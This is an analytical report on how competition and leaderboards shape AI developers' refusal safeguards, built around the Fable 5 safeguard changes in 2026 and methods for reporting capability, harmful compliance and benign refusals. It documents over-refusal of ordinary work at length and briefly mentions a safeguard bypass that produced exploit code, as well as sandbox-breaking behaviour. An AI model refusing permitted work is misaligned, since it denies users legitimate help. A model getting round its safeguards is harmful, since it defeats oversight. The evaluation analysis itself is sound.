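The final step depends on the companies regretting a general loosening, and they might not. Suppose looser models also attracted new customers worth *m* to each company. When both loosened, each would earn 6 + *m*, which is more than 10 if *m* is above 4. Both would then be happy with the result, and the conflict would be between them and the people exposed to misuse. An agreement among developers would not solve that problem, because neither company would want one.

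### What refusals do to market structure

Kireyev and Vitorino used their model of Arena users' choices to estimate how moderation policies affect market shares. Proprietary models had larger shares than open-source ones despite refusing more often. But the proprietary models' strictness made the market less concentrated, because weaker open-source models could compete for users with risky prompts.

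These results partly support the argument. A proprietary developer that loosened its restrictions could compete for the risky prompts that open-source models now win. But the results also show that a developer can stay strict and keep a large share, at least while its answers are clearly better.

Kireyev and Vitorino conclude that requiring every developer to follow the same moderation policy could increase market concentration in favor of proprietary models. In the earlier simplified example, a good answer was worth 10 from the strong model and 6 from the weak one, and the weak model won risky prompts only because it refused fewer of them. If both had to refuse 30% of those prompts, their expected values would be 7 and 4.2, and users would prefer the strong model for everything.

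A common rule could therefore weaken competition while removing the incentive to loosen restrictions. Kireyev and Vitorino describe an efficient frontier, the set of policies from which a regulator cannot improve safety without making the market more concentrated, or make the market less concentrated without reducing safety. Which of these policies a regulator should choose depends on how much harm the risky prompts lead to, and votes between two chatbot answers cannot measure that harm. A common rule would also be hard to apply to open-weight models, since users can retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing.

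### How Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards

Between June and November 2026, Anthropic tightened Fable's safeguards once and then loosened them three times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches with almost all biology questions and much security work blocked |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends the model for everyone |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a stricter cybersecurity classifier |
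| 7 August | Anthropic announces about 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 has about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions and may now look for software vulnerabilities |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 has about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

Complaints began at once. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, as saying that Fable 5 rejected even innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post. The security researcher Matt Suiche said that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. Constantin reported that blocked biology questions had become a running joke by August, and that some sessions had stopped in the middle of a task.

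#### The June withdrawal

The export controls had a different cause. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government ordered Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone.

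Anthropic then tested other models and found that all of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The company concluded that the technique had revealed no ability unique to Fable 5. It still trained a classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but the classifier also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests.

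Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the settlement as a fragile truce. Fable 5 had been unavailable for 19 days, about 5% of a year. Moving up a few places on a leaderboard would have to bring in a lot of revenue to justify risking another suspension.

#### What the percentages measure

The announced reductions are hard to combine because Anthropic described them in different ways. In August it said the update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. In September it made the narrower claim that the safeguards fired 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine.

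The September figure for cybersecurity has a similar problem. *Made with Fable 5.1* refers in one place to 60% fewer false positives and in another to about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code. Both figures could be right only if nearly all interventions were false positives, or if correct interventions fell by the same proportion. Part of the reduction came from allowing a kind of work that the old safeguards blocked. Some of it may also have come from undoing the increase in false positives in July.

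The November figures come from *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), which reports that blocks of all kinds fell by about 55%. If nearly all blocks were for cybersecurity or biology, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have been for cybersecurity, because 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%.

If the September and November measures are comparable, two successive 60% cuts reduced cybersecurity blocks to 16% of their earlier level in five months.

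### Separating the possible causes

#### Government pressure

The July tightening has the clearest cause. Anthropic believed the technique gave attackers nothing new, yet it worked with the government on a classifier to block the technique, and the controls ended soon afterwards. Without the government's intervention, the company probably would not have made that change when it did, given the drawbacks for coders.

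*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI, a competitor, to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. If the government treats leading developers alike, a developer with strict restrictions has less to fear from a rival with looser ones. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic asked for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, as either player in the payoff table might.

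#### Better classifiers

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the most detailed account of a developer loosening its restrictions. The company rewrote the rules for what its classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked internal and external experts for comments. It then retrained the classifier on new data based on those rules. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked.

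Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It could reduce this safety margin by accepting that more harmful requests will get through or by training a more accurate classifier.

Only the harmful compliance rate can distinguish between these, and Anthropic's announcements give the percentage drop in blocks but no comparable before-and-after rate for harmful requests. The relevant claim is Anthropic's statement, reported by Pogorelec, that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, but the drop in blocks is not evidence for it.

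A change in policy may not show up as such in either error rate. In September, Anthropic began allowing Fable 5.1 to search for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. If a tester relabeled that work from harmful to harmless at the same time, the benign refusal rate would fall and harmful compliance would not rise, even though the model now helped with more requests. To detect such a change, a tester has to keep the same prompts and labels throughout.

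#### User complaints and rank

Anthropic's own statements suggest that it loosened restrictions in response to users. It acknowledged frustration at launch, and it listed safeguards among the complaints of Fable 5.1's customers. These statements show that the company knew of the complaints and was willing to give them as a reason, but not how much the complaints influenced its decision or whether it would have acted as quickly if its rivals had been equally strict.

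The timing is some evidence that rankings were not the main cause of the August change. Anthropic said on the day Fable 5 came out, before outside testers had published strict scores for it, that it meant to reduce false positives after launch. It could have foreseen the effect on rankings, but the change was not simply a reaction to a bad result.

The absence of rankings from developers' stated reasons is also weak evidence that rankings didn't influence them. A company that wanted a higher rank would have good reason to talk about frustrated doctors instead, and it might sincerely care about both. Customer complaints are also partly about competition, because an unhappy customer can leave.

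A tester could gather better evidence by sending the same harmless and harmful prompts to every leading model each month and recording how often each model refuses the harmless ones and complies with the harmful ones. Rankings would be a more plausible cause of loosened restrictions if developers that had just lost places tended to loosen more than those that hadn't, and if their models then complied with more harmful requests. The tester would need to allow for new releases, since a rival's launch can lower a developer's rank and also draw away its customers, which could itself prompt loosening. Internal documents comparing filter settings by their effect on benchmark scores would be even stronger evidence.

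### Evidence against a race to loosen

Fable 5 reached the top of prominent indexes with unusually strict safeguards. According to *Behold Mythos!*, it led the Artificial Analysis index by four points with fallback switched on, and the next-best model was Anthropic's own Opus 4.8. A developer with a lead like that can lose some points to refusals and still rank first. The example is less reassuring about developers in a close race, where a few points could decide first place.

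Moonshot, too, accepted a lower score on a hacking test when it removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A wish to rank higher on that test cannot explain the choice, although Moonshot may have expected the lower score to matter little to its ordinary customers.

Refusals have also increased in some of the subjects where models have become most capable. In the protein-design test by Weidener and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless questions as Opus 4.6. If competition were steadily loosening restrictions, one would expect refusals to fall. Competition for rank could still have some influence, since refusals might have increased more without it.

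Competition may affect the release date more than the strictness of the filters. Anthropic explained in August that it had launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier because building a precise one first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Hurrying to release the model therefore led to more refusals at first, and the later loosening finished work that Anthropic had postponed. Anthropic also says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch. A company that wants to release a strong model soon has a reason to make its filters more accurate, as well as a reason to weaken them.

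Some restrictions may serve a developer's competitive interests. Fable 5's limits on AI development made it less useful to people building rival models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the release a mixture of reasonable safety policies and "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics". Anthropic said it was concerned that other developers might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Either motive could lead to the same restriction, so the restriction is poor evidence for either. Still, competition can give a developer a reason to refuse more.

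### Developers that advertise fewer refusals

Some companies treat a willingness to answer as a selling point. When Elon Musk's company xAI introduced its first Grok model in November 2023, it promised answers to "spicy" questions that most other systems rejected. Grok 3 took first place on Chatbot Arena in February 2025, though the ranking alone cannot show how much its leniency helped. The result fits the idea that voters reward lenient models, but Grok 3 was also a large new model, and its rank fell when Arena's researchers adjusted for tone and emoji.

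A company's advertising is a poor guide to what its model will refuse. Grok 4.20 refused nearly half of Weidener and colleagues' protein-design questions, though it refused few of the harmless ones. A company can evidently promise franker answers about politics or sex and still restrict answers about biology.

In 2025, the research group Nous Research published RefusalBench, a test that mostly rewards models for answering requests that others refuse. It is unrelated to the later biology test of the same name. Nous ranked its own Hermes 4 model first. Loosening a model's restrictions is a direct way to raise its rank on this kind of leaderboard, though the test rewards refusal in a few categories, such as the exploitation of children.

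Despite that first place, Hermes 4 did not reach the top of general rankings. Llama 3.3 70B, which answered almost everything in the biology test, is not near the top either. Refusing rarely may help a model that already gives excellent answers, but it does not make up for a lack of capability.

### Clauses that respond to competitors

Developers' safety frameworks, which state the safeguards a model needs before release, can make those safeguards depend on what rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which, if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area.

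To use the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the situation is real, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI reasons that its own restrictions prevent less harm once a dangerous system is available elsewhere.

That reasoning is sound if the rival's model makes the harm just as easy. It is weaker if OpenAI's model is more capable, since its answers could still give an attacker more help than the rival's. The first criterion Anthropic proposed in June for judging jailbreaks, or ways around safeguards, would help assess this. It measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already provide.

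A footnote in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar provision. It allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's reasoning was that it would then be adding little to the risk. The company promised that it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

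Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, making more of it depend on other companies. The new version dropped a commitment to pause if safeguards were not ready, and it separated the measures Anthropic would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Chris Painter, of the evaluation group METR, worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never trigger an alarm.

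In the repeated version of the payoff example, a clause like OpenAI's resembles a promise to loosen restrictions if a rival does. It could discourage a rival from loosening first, since the rival would soon lose its advantage. But a developer far behind the leaders may have little to lose, and everyone else could then treat its release as permission to follow. The condition that OpenAI remain the more protective company limits how far it can loosen each time, but not how many times it can do so.

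These clauses concern severe risks, and none of them mentions rank as a reason. They show that leading developers consider competitors' safeguards when setting their own, which supports part of the argument that rankings push developers to loosen restrictions, but they are not evidence that leaderboard positions affect the decision.

### Keeping a high rank without loosening

#### Restricted access

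A developer can sell a restricted ability to customers it has checked. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program give approved professionals versions of its models with fewer limits in their own field. Anthropic also offers Claude Security, which uses Mythos to scan a customer's code for vulnerabilities. Pogorelec reports that enterprise customers can use it without joining the cyber program. They benefit from the ability but can't direct the model freely.

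In the payoff example, restricted access lowers *t*, because the developer no longer has to loosen the public model to serve its most demanding customers. But it also limits who can use the model. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, only a set of US organizations had access. A small company may also find it hard to run a program for checking users.

#### Publishing the higher of two scores

A developer with two versions can also put the less restricted one in its launch table. In R&D World's (2026) comparison of the June scores, many of Fable 5's entries are asterisks, which mean that its score effectively matched Mythos 5's except when a classifier intervened. The entry for Humanity's Last Exam is one of these, and Artificial Analysis saw fallback on 9% of that exam's questions, so the exception was not trivial. Interconnects warned at the time that the public would not necessarily get the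 published scores.

Anthropic's September launch page was clearer. Its table lists separate Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, with Mythos 5.1 scoring higher. In a note, Anthropic says it tested Fable 5.1 with its production safeguards on and that their interventions probably lowered its results. A company that cared only about appearances could have published just the higher score. Someone who copies the table carelessly could still attribute the Mythos 5.1 score to Fable 5.1, the public model.

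For version 5.2, Anthropic reported that Mythos rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled, a gap of about 150 vulnerabilities. This is a fair comparison of what the two models can do, but it doesn't show how either model would rank in the form the public receives.

#### Improving the substitute

When a leaderboard allows fallback, a better substitute raises the score even if the filter stays the same. By August, Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as Fable 5's substitute for biology. If a model refuses 40% of a biology test and the new substitute is 5 points more accurate on those questions, the score with fallback rises by 2 points. The developer's model moves up the ranking and users get better answers, but the substitute may also give more useful help with harmful requests it fails to refuse.

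#### Testing many variants in private

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on Arena before releasing Llama 4. They argued that companies gain an unfair advantage if they can test many variants and publish only the best. Arena replied that its testing policy was public and open to every developer, that trying several variants helps companies find what users like, and that it publishes scores only for publicly released models.

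Luck accounts for part of the advantage. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants with 1,000 votes each, giving each rating a standard error of about 11 points. On average, the highest-rated variant would be rated about 22 points above its true strength. Rating the chosen model only on votes cast after its selection removes this upward bias.

Suppose a developer tests several variants of a model that are equally good when they answer, but some refuse 10% of prompts and others refuse none. By the earlier estimates, the strict ones would rate roughly 25 points lower. A developer that releases whichever variant wins the most votes will then tend to release a lenient one, even if nobody at the company decided to loosen a restriction. Fresh votes would confirm the choice, because voters do prefer that variant. To notice that it was selecting for leniency, the developer would have to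 measure each variant's harmful compliance rate before choosing.

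## How to report capability and restrictions together

A ranking can order models by what they can do, by what their users receive, or by how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A model can rank differently on each measure, so the publisher has to choose one before testing and state the choice beside the results.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives similar advice for capability tests in general. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. Under this guidance, evaluators should first decide why they are testing, because the purpose affects the choice of benchmark, the scoring and the reporting. The guidance doesn't cover refusal testing, so publishers still have to work out their own rules for it.

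### Choose the question, then the version

| Question | Version to test | Score to lead with | Publish beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could the weights do in the wrong hands? | The model with classifiers and fallback switched off | Score without safeguards | Remaining refusals, and any steps taken to reduce them |
| Which product should someone choose? | The public product, reached the way its users reach it | Fallback score if users get fallback, strict score if they don't | The other score, and refusals by subject |
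| How well does the system separate harmful from harmless requests? | The public product with all its safeguards | Harmful compliance rate and benign refusal rate | Youden's J |

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) separates the first and third questions. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a study of a Chinese open-weight model, reports capability scores for American models tested with classifiers and similar safeguards disabled. It reports safeguard results in a separate section, based on the versions available to the public.

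CAISI used one benchmark, ExploitBench, to test both capability and safeguards. In ExploitBench, an agent tries to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. With safeguards off, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. For the safeguard test, CAISI ran ten of the tasks and counted how many messages each public model completed before it began to block or refuse. GLM-5.2 never refused. A single ranking of "cyber performance" would have had to leave out one of these results.

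Switching off the classifiers does not remove refusals that a model learned in training, and CAISI left those in place. A score measured this way can therefore understate what the weights could do for someone who retrained them. The International Network suggests getting closer to the upper limit by rewording prompts over successive runs to reduce refusals and documenting each change. Models may then receive different prompts, but the tester should grade all their answers by the same criteria.

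A ranking for buyers needs to compare the models they can use. As thezvi points out, an ordinary customer's alternative to Fable was Opus, not Mythos. In mid-June, after Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) kept the model at the top of its index with 60 points, but noted that nobody could use it and named Opus 4.8, with 56 points, as the leading available model.

### What each entry should record

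Artificial Analysis puts the substitute in the model's label, as in "Claude Fable 5 (with Opus 4.8 fallback)". Anyone who copies the row then copies the most important condition with it. A full entry needs more than a label can hold:

- The exact model, its reasoning setting, the access path and the agent software.
- The test date and the version of the benchmark or index.
- The classifier settings, as far as the tester knows them, and the fallback model.
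- The rule for scoring refusals, and the refusal rate in each subject.
- The cost per task, including blocked attempts and the substitute's work.
- The margin of error, and the number of tasks and runs behind it.

Agent software belongs on the list because it can change how often a model refuses. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time on one biology benchmark in an agent program called Pi, and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on most of the company's benchmarks, so testers cannot apply a standard correction.

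Reporting refusal rates by subject is just as important. LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 almost always refused work on pathogens but never refused work on model organisms such as zebrafish and mice. An average of the two rates would mislead both virologists and developmental biologists about how often the model would refuse their work.

Fallback rates also have to use the same unit to be comparable. In June, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback occurred on about 8% of index tasks. In September, it reported that substitute models produced about 4% of Fable 5.1's output tokens (Artificial Analysis, 2026). These figures don't show that fallback halved, because a substitute that takes over near the end of a long task adds one to the task count but may write only a few of the task's tokens.

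Recording the fallback model can be difficult because Anthropic now offers a default setting that picks a substitute according to the type of refusal. Anthropic doesn't publish this routing for each model, and its recommendations can change. A tester who wants a repeatable result can instead name the substitutes in each request, but the result will then describe that setup and not necessarily the default one. In either case, the response records each attempt and the model that made it, so the tester can publish the actual mix of models.

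#### Rules that publishers leave unstated

Some rankings state how they handle refusals. AI Stupid Level, a small live ranking of coding ability, drops any task that a model declines and scores the model on the rest, on the grounds that a refusal is a decision about content and does not measure ability. This answered-only score has the bias described earlier.

Epoch AI, a research group that runs and collects benchmarks, gives no explicit rule for refusals in its public explanation of its methods. On GPQA Diamond, however, a response earns no points if it lacks a line in the required answer format. A refusal would normally lack that line and so count as a wrong answer. Epoch AI also publishes the full logs of many of its runs, so readers can count the refusals.

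The Epoch AI Capabilities Index draws on 59 benchmarks, some that Epoch AI runs and others from outside leaderboards. Each outside leaderboard may treat refusals differently, so one model's index value could combine strict scores with fallback scores, which makes it harder to interpret.

#### Cost and uncertainty

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that rerouted requests still count toward the bill and push total costs up. They don't always raise the average cost per task, because the substitute, Opus 4.8, is cheaper. In mid-June, Artificial Analysis put the average cost of an index task at $3.25 for Fable 5 with fallback and $1.78 for Opus 4.8. If a classifier blocked a typical task immediately and without charge, the task would cost about $1.78, but if Fable 5 had already used more than $1.47 by then, it would cost more than the $3.25 average.

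The subject of a request also affects whether a refusal is billed. As of September 2026, Anthropic charged for biology refusals that came before any output, but not for cybersecurity refusals at the same stage. It charged for any refusal that came partway through an answer.

Refusal and compliance rates need margins of error as much as capability scores do. CAISI's set of malicious cyber requests has 30 items. If a model fulfilled none of them, its true compliance rate on similar harmful requests could still be as high as 9.5%, because a model with that rate would have a 5% chance of fulfilling none of the 30 (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). A table that listed only "0%" would greatly overstate the evidence.

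The entry should also state what the margin of error covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks can conflate different notions of performance and misstate uncertainty. One margin might describe how much the score would vary if the tester repeated the same questions. A wider one would describe how much the score might change with new questions of the same type.

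### When a score expires

A public product's score reflects both the model's weights and its safeguards, and the developer can change the safeguards without renaming the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* calls such a score "a moving target". A score measured without safeguards stays valid longer, because retuning a classifier does not change what the weights can do.

Strict scores go out of date fastest. In June, Fable 5's strict score on GPQA Diamond was 56%, with about 41% of the questions refused. If Anthropic's August update had cut those refusals by 85%, as it did biology fallbacks overall, the refusal rate would have dropped to about 6% and the strict score risen to about 88%. The real change was probably smaller, because GPQA's questions are graduate-level and the update focused on simpler ones. Even so, reports should not use the June rank to describe the August product.

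The cost can change too. On 24 July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an average cost of $2.75 per index task for Fable 5 with fallback, 15% less than in June, while the cost for Opus 4.8 barely changed. The stricter classifier that Anthropic introduced on 1 July could have caused this by sending more work to the cheaper substitute. Artificial Analysis did not explain the drop, which could also have come from a change in how it ran Fable 5.

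Changes to the test can also make a score obsolete. Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the Artificial Analysis index on 9 June and 60 a week later, after Artificial Analysis had replaced and reweighted some of the evaluations. Fable 5 had been unavailable for most of that week. Its lead over GPT-5.5 stayed at about 5 points, but comparing its old score with GPT-5.5's new one would have overstated that lead.

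A publisher can watch for retuning without repeating the whole benchmark by running two small sets of harmless questions every week, one that the product used to refuse and one that it used to answer. If the first set has 50 questions, an 85% cut in refusals would leave only seven or eight, too large a drop to attribute to chance. The second set would catch a tightening like the one in July. When the results on either set change clearly, the publisher would mark the old score as expired and run the full benchmark again.

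### When refusing is the correct result

Counting every refusal as a failure makes sense on a science exam, but less sense on a test that includes situations where the agent should stop. *MemRiskBench* (Jiang, Yuan and Li, 2026) addresses this by scoring the same runs twice.

One benchmark has 120 scripted episodes that test how agents use information they have stored over a long interaction. In some episodes, the agent might reveal one user's information to another. In others, it might forget an earlier restriction, such as an instruction not to send something. By default, an agent that refuses to act fails the episode. But refusing is the safe outcome for these two risks, so a second set of scores counts it as a pass in those episodes.

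The smallest of the five models tested, Qwen2.5-1.5B, shows why both scores are useful. It averaged about 78% across all the benchmark's checks, but by the default rule it passed only one of 24 episodes about revealing information. It may have leaked data in the other 23, or it may have refused in some of them, and the default rule counts both as failures. The paper's introduction pairs the 78% average with a 4% leakage rate, which appears to be a mistake, because in the results 4% is the share of episodes the model passed.

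The safety-aware score cannot replace the default score, because an agent that refused everything would get full marks on both risks and be useless as an assistant. A publisher that shows only one score should choose the default score for readers who need the work done, and the safety-aware score for readers who want to know how often an agent causes harm.

### Ways to combine capability and safety

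Many readers want one ranking that reflects both capability and safety. The three models in this example are invented. Capability is a benchmark score out of 100. The safety score is Youden's J multiplied by 100, which equals 100 minus the sum of the two error rates in percent.

| Model | Capability | Harmful compliance | Benign refusals | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 90 | 35% | 5% | 60 |
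| Birch | 80 | 2% | 20% | 78 |
| Cedar | 70 | 6% | 2% | 92 |

#### A weighted sum

The combined score is *wC* + (1 − *w*)*S*, where *C* is capability, *S* is the safety score and *w* is the weight on capability.

| Weight on capability | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.6 | Ash, Birch, Cedar |
| 60% | 78.0 | 79.2 | 78.8 | Birch, Cedar, Ash |
| 30% | 69.0 | 78.6 | 85.4 | Cedar, Birch, Ash |

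Any of the three can rank first, and lowering the weight on capability from 70% to 30% reverses the order. The test results can't determine the right weight, because it depends on how much harm the publisher will accept in return for capability. At 70%, a model can offset a rise of 10 percentage points in harmful compliance by gaining 4.3 points on the capability test. Few people would accept that exchange if the harmful requests concerned pathogens.

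Equal weights still give safety more influence on the order, because the safety scores are spread over 32 points and the capability scores over only 20. At 50% each, Cedar wins with 81. If the publisher first rescales both columns to run from 0 to 100, a step most readers would never notice, Birch wins with 53, and Ash and Cedar tie at 50.

The sum also hides which type of error a model makes. Birch's combined score of about 79 doesn't show that it refuses one harmless request in five, or that it is the least likely of the three models to help with a harmful one. If the capability column holds strict scores, needless refusals lower Birch's total twice, once in each column. If it holds fallback scores, part of Birch's capability score comes from another model's answers.

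#### A minimum threshold

A publisher can instead exclude any model that fulfils more than a set percentage of harmful requests and rank the rest by capability. Only Birch qualifies if the limit is 5%. Raising the limit to 10% also admits Cedar, but Birch still ranks first.

*Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals*, an essay from the research group TAIRC, recommends a hard limit on severe harm and a separate tolerance for false refusals. If the publisher allowed at most 10% of each type of error, Birch would drop out, leaving only Cedar. If it allowed at most 5% of each, no model would qualify, which is useful to know for a buyer who needs both error rates to be low.

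Thresholds suit severe harms because no amount of capability can make up for failing one. Their weakness is that a difference small enough to be due to chance can decide whether a model passes. Cedar's rate is one point over the 5% limit, but if the test had 100 harmful requests, that rate would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. The publisher should set the limits before it sees the results, and mark any model whose margin of error includes a limit.

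Artificial Analysis already uses thresholds within single tasks. In its version of AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, an agent gets no credit for a task if it breaks any condition it was supposed to leave intact, no matter how much of the work it finished. These conditions cover damage done during a task, not whether a model refuses misuse. The benchmark contributes 5% of the company's overall index, where strong results on other benchmarks can offset the zeros.

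#### A plot, or separate columns

A plot of capability against safety can show the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both measures. All three invented models are on it, because among them, the more capable a model is, the lower its safety score. A fourth model that scored 75 for capability and 70 for safety would not be on it, because Birch scores higher on both.

The plot needs no weights, and it rightly leaves the choice between Ash and Cedar to the reader. But it doesn't identify a single best model, and it still combines the two error rates on one axis. Small chance differences can also move a model off the frontier. Artificial Analysis uses this type of plot to compare intelligence with the number of tokens a model needs, and it could easily add one for safety.

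Reports should by default list capability, compliance with harmful requests, and refusals of benign requests in separate columns, because this loses the least information. A buyer can then apply a threshold, and a publisher that also wants a combined score can show how the ranking changes with the weight given to each measure.

### The safetywashing objection

All these methods assume that the safety column contains information that the capability column lacks. However, *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of chat models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. In a weighted sum, such a safety score would mostly count capability a second time.

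A safety score can be accurate even if it correlates highly with capability. A more capable model may understand requests better and so make fewer mistakes about which are harmful, and its users benefit whatever the cause. But the correlation weakens any claim that safety work produced the improvement. A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, since a test that graded answers at random would have no correlation with capability.

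Later results suggest that tests based on refusals often have a different problem, because a score that counts only refusals of harmful prompts may measure general caution more than capability. In ELBench, the education benchmark discussed earlier, safety and general capability had a weak negative correlation across nine models. *Measuring Refusal Quality* cites OR-Bench, a 2024 study of 25 models, in which models that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless prompts on sensitive subjects (rank correlation 0.878).

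Changing the safeguards while keeping the weights fixed is a more direct way to check whether a safety score merely follows capability. For example, the claude.ai system prompt removed most of version 5.1's harmful answers, and that drop can't be due to a more capable model because the weights stayed the same. A safety score that hardly changes when a developer adds or removes effective safeguards is a poor measure of them.

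### Private questions and unrestricted models

Two practical obstacles can prevent a publisher from following this procedure, and the first is data retention. Test makers keep questions private, as the International Network recommends, so that models cannot learn the answers in training. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because of Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule for the model, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that other evaluators also withheld their prompts.

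Keeping a prompt for 30 days is different from training on it, but a test maker can't easily check what happens to the copies. It could ask for an exemption from retention. It could also send only a sample of its questions and replace those afterward, but using fewer questions would make the score less precise. For a model that solves half the tasks, the standard error is 2.5 points with 400 questions and about 7 points with 50, and an error of 7 points is too large to separate most leading models.

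The other obstacle is access to versions without safeguards. Government institutes often have it, but most companies that publish rankings can test only the public product. ExecutiveGov, a news site that covers US agencies, reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations and that developers frequently gave it models with safeguards reduced or removed. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute ran the American models with these safeguards disabled, and they warned readers that the public versions have them enabled.

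Evaluators with early access can still lack suitable tests, as the evaluation group METR did when it tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview during a limited period in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated that the model could complete half of the tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Artificial Analysis also tested Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 before their release, with Anthropic's support. A publisher that tests a model before release should repeat at least part of the test on the public version, in case the developer adjusts the safeguards before launch.

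A publisher without an unrestricted version of a model can still report the range described earlier, from the strict score to the strict score plus the refusal rate. This range is informative when refusals are rare. On TxBench-PP, one of LatchBio's benchmarks, Fable 5.1 answered only seven of 100 tasks, so its unrestricted score could lie anywhere in a 93-point range. In a ranking of models' underlying capability, the publisher should leave Fable 5.1's score blank and give the refusal rate as the reason.
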